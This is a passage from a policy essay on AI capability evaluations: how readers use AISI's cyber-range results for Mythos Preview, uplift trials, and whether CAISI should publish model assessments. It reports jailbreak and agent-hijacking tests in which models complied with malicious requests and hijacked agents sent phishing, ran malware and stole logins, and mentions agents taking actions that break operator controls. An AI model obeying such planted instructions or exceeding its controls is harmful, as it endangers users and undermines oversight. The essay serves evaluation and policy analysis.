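Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, so after 3 successes the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the newer version were no better than the old one, a gap as large as 3 versus 6 successes would appear by chance about 37% of the time. The newer version also succeeded on Cooling Tower, where the old one had failed, which makes a real improvement more likely.

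If a regulator applied the 10% threshold from the paper's example to this network, the April result would fall slightly short of the usual standard of proof, because a model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would finish at least three of ten attempts about 7% of the time. The May result would leave little doubt that the true rate was above 10%, because such a model would finish six or more only about once in 7,000 tests.

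The simulated network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model started with access to it and instructions to attack. The test didn't penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

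The 20-hour figure is easy to misread as the model's time horizon, but it is an estimate for a single attack.

| Reader and decision | What they can learn from the result | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: whether to release the model, and with which safeguards | The model can carry out a whole intrusion, and the step counts show how far failed attempts get | Success rates with the planned safeguards on, and against active defenders |
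| Regulator: whether to act against a company | There is a concrete reason to ask how the developer controls this ability | The same test on every company's models, more attempts, and a link to a risk that the law covers |
| Export official: who may have the model | Mythos Preview got further than the other models AISI compared | Results for the best foreign models, and the model's value to skilled state hackers |
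| Insurer: what to charge for cyber cover | Intruders may take over weakly protected clients more often | How often intruders get in, how often monitoring stops them, and what a takeover costs |
| Company buying a model: which one to use, and how to protect itself | Badly maintained systems are a bigger risk, whichever model it buys | Results against its own defences, and evidence about the job it wants the model to do |
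| Newspaper reader: what to worry about and whom to press for action | AI can take over a poorly protected network in a test | How common such networks are, and whether their bank or hospital has one |

Other work fills some of these gaps. AISI's July study of open-weight models gave export officials a comparison with Chinese ones. AISI's April post also gave companies practical advice, including regular security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging.

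News coverage of AISI's tests varied in how well it informed readers. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from AISI* is accurate, but "all" means two simulations. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word doesn't appear in AISI's April post. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* was more informative because its headline mentions the limits and the article notes that the tests had no defenders.

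The most common gap in the table is the link between a score and actual harm. As one of their priorities for AI security, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted called for frameworks that connect AI capabilities with their effects on security and society.

### Where the readers' needs conflict

AISI's April post uses several set-ups to handle the conflict between judging one model and tracking a trend. Easy hacking challenges have a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and the post compares their results back to 2022. Harder challenges have 50 million tokens and results only since August 2025. The simulated networks have 100 million tokens.

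AISI expects networks without defences to become too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it plans new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Success rates on the new networks won't be directly comparable with the 3 out of 10 on The Last Ones.

The best score also depends on the reader. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the share of attacks completed jumped from 0% to 30%, while the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22. Completed attacks are the better measure for a developer worried about a model acting alone, and average steps are better for following progress. AISI could report both from the same runs, so this conflict is fairly easy to resolve.

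The conflict between worst case and typical use is harder to resolve. Suppose intruders using Mythos Preview get into the networks of 20 small companies covered by the same insurer each year. If they take over 30% of those networks, as in AISI's test, the insurer pays for 6 takeovers. If the companies' monitoring stops four in five of those, it pays for an average of 1.2. At a hypothetical $500,000 per takeover, the insurer pays $3 million a year in the first case and $600,000 in the second.

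A developer has good reason to plan for the higher figure, since attackers can look for the companies with no monitoring. An insurer that based every client's premium on it would lose its well-protected clients to a competitor. AISI can't produce the lower figure by rewriting its report, because it didn't test the model against defenders. Blackwell's theorem implies that reworking a result can lose information but can't add any.

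A company that disputes a finding will want to know exactly how the test worked, but a published test soon loses its value. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn those particular tests. AISI published a paper describing its network. If it kept the exact set-up private and had a cleared body repeat the test, regulators could rely on the result without every reader seeing the same amount of detail.

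### Questions or novices

A model can carry out the attack itself in a cyber test, but in biology and chemistry a person usually has to do the laboratory work, so testers have to choose between asking the model questions and observing people who use it.

DualChem, an example of the first method, has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale AI built it with CAISI, which chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they recognised them as potentially dangerous, and their willingness to answer didn't depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

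Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy alone doesn't measure this, as Anthropic found with its quick biology tests. A novice might also have found the same answer online.

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested novices directly in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They gave some of the 153 participants access to AI models from mid-2025 and the rest only the internet. Of those with a model, 5.2% completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Since AISI had found that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions and laboratory troubleshooting, knowing the answer seems to have been only a small part of the difficulty for these novices.

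But the percentages come from 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. With so few successes, access to a model could have cut the success rate to about a fifth or nearly tripled it. Researchers would need about 640 participants, more than four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. Counting how many steps each person finishes, as AISI does with its network, would give more information without adding so many participants.

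Hong also co-authored a paper on the difficulties of such trials, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

Developers can use a question set during training, because it is quick to run and they can repeat it on each version. DualChem's finding about models that answer questions they have flagged also points to a safeguard developers could fix. An export official could use the scores to roughly compare American and foreign models, and a chemical company could use them to shorten its list of candidates.

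Regulators would struggle to justify a restriction with a score of 67%. A trial that showed large uplift would be a stronger justification, and legislators would find it much easier to understand. The trial of 2025 models is weak evidence for either side. It gives legislators a reason not to assume that high scores mean amateurs can make a pathogen, but it does not prove that newer models are safe. Neither method helps an insurer or a bank with a customer-service agent.

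NIST is working on shared methods for these studies. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, published on 24 November 2026, it requests comments on a first draft by 22 February 2027. ("SI" means "super intelligence".) An earlier draft covered only automated benchmarks, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, so the agency is producing separate guidance for benchmarks and uplift studies.

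A common method would make uplift studies easier to compare, but it can't determine who should take part, since developers and export officials worry about different users. A standard could instead require every study to report the participants' experience, the tools the comparison group had, the training everyone received and the definition of success. Medical researchers already use a similar checklist, CONSORT, for clinical trials.

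### One core test with several reports

A possible compromise is to run one core test and write a different report for each reader. NIST does something similar for software that estimates age from photographs. Its broadest test uses about 6.2 million visa photos. Biometric Update's *NIST age estimation results show why rankings change by use case* explains that the company ROC has the most accurate algorithm across all ages, with an average error of 2.3 years. Innovatrics leads for ages 13 to 17, and Onfido leads for ages 65 and over. A social media company screening teenagers and a pharmacy with mostly older customers can therefore use the same test and choose different products.

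NIST can do this because it has millions of photographs and knows how old the people in them are, so it can divide the results by age and still have plenty of data in each group. AISI had ten attempts on one network, and nobody has a list of models known to be dangerous. NIST also runs separate tests for some uses, including one that uses airport photos to measure how often software accepts people below the legal drinking age.

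For dangerous capabilities, sharing the test environment would make more sense than sharing a single set of results, because the environment takes months to build but is cheap to reuse. At $85 an attempt, roughly what AISI paid for a long attack with a Claude Opus model, 100 attempts with defenders and 100 without would cost $17,000 per model. If a model succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, the plausible range for its true success rate would be 21% to 40%, compared with 7% to 65% if it succeeded in 3 of 10.

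AISI would have to build the defences first, but several readers could then use the same environment. Developers would look at the results without safeguards or defenders, insurers at the results with defenders, and export officials at the gap between American and foreign models. Regulators would get every company's results under the same conditions. These readers should agree on the conditions before anyone builds the environment, because separate reports for each reader can only include results from tests that were run.

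This arrangement would not help a bank choose an email agent. Buyers and insurers would do better to share a separate set of tests for workplace agents, and each company could add its own tools and data.

If models find a way to cheat on a single core test, or developers train on something too similar, every reader gets the same wrong answer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends some overlap between the tests in a set for a related reason, since a model may pass or fail any one of them by luck or because of a hidden assumption. Governments that share a core test should therefore keep paying for at least one independent test of the same ability, even though that reduces the saving.

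## Whether governments should publish what they find

Several readers can use the same test only if they are allowed to see the results. When a government body runs the test, officials make that decision. Recently, Britain's AISI, which used to share its findings mainly with officials and developers, has begun publishing many of them, while its American counterpart, CAISI, has largely stopped publishing detailed reports on named models.

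### Two bodies with different readers

In its first two years, AISI wrote mostly for people who could act privately on its findings, such as developers who could fix a safeguard before release and ministers who could plan. Its Trends Report of December 2025 was also for the public but did not name models. In 2026, AISI published results for named models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, released the next month, CAISI was to study Chinese models and publish the results "as appropriate". By August 2026 it had published five reports on Chinese open-weight models, according to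 *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security commentary by a former official who led the State Department's AI diplomacy.

CAISI could test these models without anyone's permission because it could download them and run them on its own servers. AISI mostly tested American models that developers had agreed to share, so it had more reason to be discreet.

CAISI also has a much smaller budget than AISI, although press reports disagree about how much smaller. Transformer puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, just over a sixth of AISI's, by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* counts only the annual appropriation of $10 million, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The $10 million is a better guide to what CAISI can rely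 on, since the loan runs out. Just Security's commentator estimates that a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models, would cost $60 million a year. A bill in the House of Representatives would provide $20 million.

### The DeepSeek study

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

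The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents running on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to hijack them. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details.

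The hijacking result could change a purchase. In the earlier example, model Y obeyed 1% of 500 planted instructions, a rate that cost the bank $10,000 a year. A model 12 times as likely to obey would cost it $120,000. If that model made as many ordinary mistakes as Y, the bank should choose it only if running it cost less than $10,000 a year. The jailbreak result matters to a company offering a chatbot to the public, but is less informative about criminals, who can download an open-weight model and remove its refusals altogether.

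Lutnick presented the study as a contest between countries, announcing that "American AI dominates" and calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the phrase "adversary AI". MeriTalk set Lutnick's claims beside CAISI's own caveats that its measurements had "methodological limitations" and that including models in the study did not "assert their superiority over any other model". A foreign company could reasonably suspect that a department promoting American products would not have published the opposite result, and that suspicion makes even a careful test less useful.

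CAISI's later reports also weakened two of the study's main claims. On 1 May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July it found that no publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Attacks tailored to the model did work, but GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than other open models. A buyer who had read only Lutnick's statement might have ruled out every Chinese model for reasons that no longer applied to all of them.

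NIST used the study to warn consumers, companies building on DeepSeek and people concerned with national security. Some may have become more careful, but Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported in July 2026 that American companies were increasingly moving to cheaper Chinese models. It also reported that the administration had considered several restrictions on those models but dropped them for fear of stifling innovation.

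### How CAISI stopped publishing

In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI new models to test before public release. By 11 May the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The department did not immediately explain why.

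*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report that appeared in Hindustan Times in June, gave an explanation based on unnamed sources. White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished the executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. The following week, officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI continued to test models for the government.

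Some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to take control of testing. The order had given the NSA the leading role, and some in the administration thought it had created a new group to do CAISI's job. OpenAI argued for giving CAISI more resources, while David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow releases.

Despite the halt, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July and a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI six days later. Both reports were about Chinese models. Officials may have meant the halt to cover only American models, or may have relaxed it after a few weeks. CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned between the two reports, after three months in the job.

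The GLM-5.2 assessment also has no chapter on censorship, a subject CAISI used to cover. Its chapters are on capabilities, hijacking and safeguards. The 2025 study had found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. A later report found that another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

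On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September the removal of the directors, the deleted agreements and the blocked reports. He also asked whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

In the autumn the government renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, adopting Trump's preferred term for AI. The new name was in use by mid-October. NIST's general page on AI, last edited on 30 September, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

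On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was also running it. Critics feared the White House would alter or suppress findings the industry disliked. Others thought that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a president who takes more interest in a testing body may fund it better and also interfere with it more.

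### What CAISI still publishes

The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That is truer of its reports on particular models than of its guidance, which it has continued to publish. On 16 October it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. In November it published its draft on uplift studies.

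According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices deal with cases in which AI agents, without being told to, take significant actions that break the operator's controls. Under these practices, developers should give agents access only to what a task requires, test the controls before relying on them, and restart agents only after checking that the monitoring and shutdown systems work. They should also report incidents and near misses to the government and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible.

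This guidance can change what developers do, and it helps small companies that could not write such rules themselves. But it contains no results, so it can't help a bank choose between two models or help a legislator judge how dangerous the newest ones are. In late November, the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still described the centre as responsible for assessing American and foreign models. Its staff can do this work without anyone outside the government learning what they found.

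### The case for secrecy

Attackers can read public reports. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks, which could help a criminal choose a model. But he could learn this by downloading the model and trying it, so publishing the result saves him little time or money. A working method for getting past a closed model's safeguards, or details of an unpatched software flaw, would be much more useful to him. CAISI already separates results from sensitive details in its biology tests, where it publishes the scores and keeps the sensitive questions private.

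Secrecy may also encourage developers to share more. Governments need them to provide unreleased models and to switch off safeguards for testing, and in Britain and the United States they can refuse. Suppose that a government's own use of a finding is worth G, and that other people's use of it is worth P after subtracting any help to attackers. If publishing creates a chance c that the developer will refuse to take part, publication is better when:

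(1 − c) × (G + P) > G, which means c < P / (G + P)

If the public's use of the findings is worth as much as the government's, publishing is better unless it would drive developers away more than half the time. If the public's use is worth a quarter as much, publishing is better unless it would drive developers away more than 20% of the time.

The record so far suggests that publishing does little to make developers less cooperative. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to testing while CAISI was still publishing. However, these reports mostly made American models look good, and developers might become less cooperative if CAISI published one that made their own model look dangerous. A law that lets officials demand access, as the EU's does, would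 largely remove this problem.

Officials can also act sooner on a finding they don't have to defend in public. They could warn hospitals about a suspected danger while the testers are still checking it. Some decisions don't require publication. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to help evaluate AI during procurement. If a model did badly, officials could refuse to buy it without telling anyone else.

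Secrecy would deny other buyers the benefit, however. Suppose 1,000 firms face the same choice as the bank, which saved $20,000 a year by using a security test to choose between two models. Publishing the result would be worth $20 million a year to them, more than CAISI's annual budget. Keeping it secret for eight months would cost them about $13 million. This estimate overstates the value of publishing, because some firms would run their own tests or ignore the government's.

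A Just Security commentator writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but that the government held the results for months while Commerce Department leaders were indecisive. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and the September study, so many users adopted them before they could read the government's findings.

### The case for publication

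Government reports let buyers check developers' claims against tests the developers didn't select. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI put the gap at eight months. It had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and two of them were tests that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on.

Publication also lets outsiders check the government's findings. AISI and CAISI used different tasks, yet both found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which makes the result more credible. Other published results match less closely. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning software flaws into attacks, but the joint report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24%. The testers may have used different settings, and the gap is too small to matter to most readers, but outsiders could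 not have noticed it if the reports had been secret.

Ministers and officials can ask for a secret briefing, but legislators who want a new law need published evidence, because they have to persuade colleagues and voters and can't quote a classified report to them. Secrecy also makes it harder to justify restricting a model. A commentator in Just Security argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

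Finally, publication makes political editing easier to see. Khanna could ask about the missing censorship results because earlier reports had included them. If CAISI had always reported in secret, an official could have removed those results without anyone outside noticing.

In October 2024, researchers in a NIST exercise found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, along with weaknesses in NIST's guidance for testing them. MPost's *NIST’s Unpublished AI Risk Study Remains Shelved Amid Administrative Change* (2025) reports that NIST finished a study of the exercise near the end of Biden's term but withheld it after Trump took office because it might conflict with the new administration's policies. Companies using the guidance therefore missed a chance to correct it. Trump's AI Action Plan later asked agencies to organise a similar exercise.

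A testing body that publishes its findings may still face pressure to produce results that suit a minister's speech. Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek study shows how political influence can occur without anyone changing a number. Publishing the full methods and caveats helps because readers can compare them with what the minister says.

### Partial release

A government can publish some of a finding, or publish it later, and each choice leaves out different readers.

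| What the government releases | Who can act on it | Which decisions it can't inform |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, immediately | Everyone, including attackers | Any that depend on tests developers would then refuse |
| Scores and comparisons, without questions or attack methods | Buyers, legislators and other governments | A developer's repairs, unless it gets the details privately |
| Everything, after a delay | Legislators and researchers | Purchases and releases in the meantime |
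| Trends without the models' names | Ministers planning for the next few years | Choices between models, and action against one company |
| Everything, but only to chosen organisations | Officials and those organisations | Choices by everybody else |

For a model that people can already use, it seems best for governments to publish the score, the test conditions and a comparison, which are what most readers need. A developer that disputes the result could see the rest in confidence.

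If a model is unreleased, waiting until its release to publish does customers little harm, because they can't buy it yet. The joint report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the public could first use the model and four days before the deadline for Moonshot to release its weights, so companies could read it before deciding whether to download them. But a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, so people at risk may need an earlier private warning even if the full report has to wait.

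A long delay makes a report much less useful. AISI estimates that the length of the hacking tasks the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which means it grows about threefold in eight months. A government that delays a report until somebody fixes a flaw should therefore set a final publication date, or the developer could keep the report secret by never finishing the repair.

Giving the details only to chosen organisations makes sense when the recipients can fix something, such as the software that hospitals use. Choosing the recipients is difficult because large banks and technology companies usually have contacts in government, while a small hospital may need the warning more and never receive it.

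A testing body could also make interference easier to detect, even when it has to keep a report secret for a time. It could publish a list of the models it has tested, with the date it finished each assessment and the reason for withholding any results. On the day it finishes a report, it could publish a separate hash for each chapter, as Anthropic did for its descriptions of unfixed flaws. When the report came out, anyone could check whether a chapter was missing or changed, so officials could not withhold one secretly.

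Publishing jointly with another government would also help, because neither could easily change the results alone. Just Security's commentator wants the United States and its close allies to regularly conduct assessments like the one of Kimi K3, partly so that Beijing could less easily dismiss them as protectionism. The bill that would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million would also write CAISI's current role into law. Congress could add a requirement that the centre publish its findings within a fixed period and explain any exception to the committees that oversee it.
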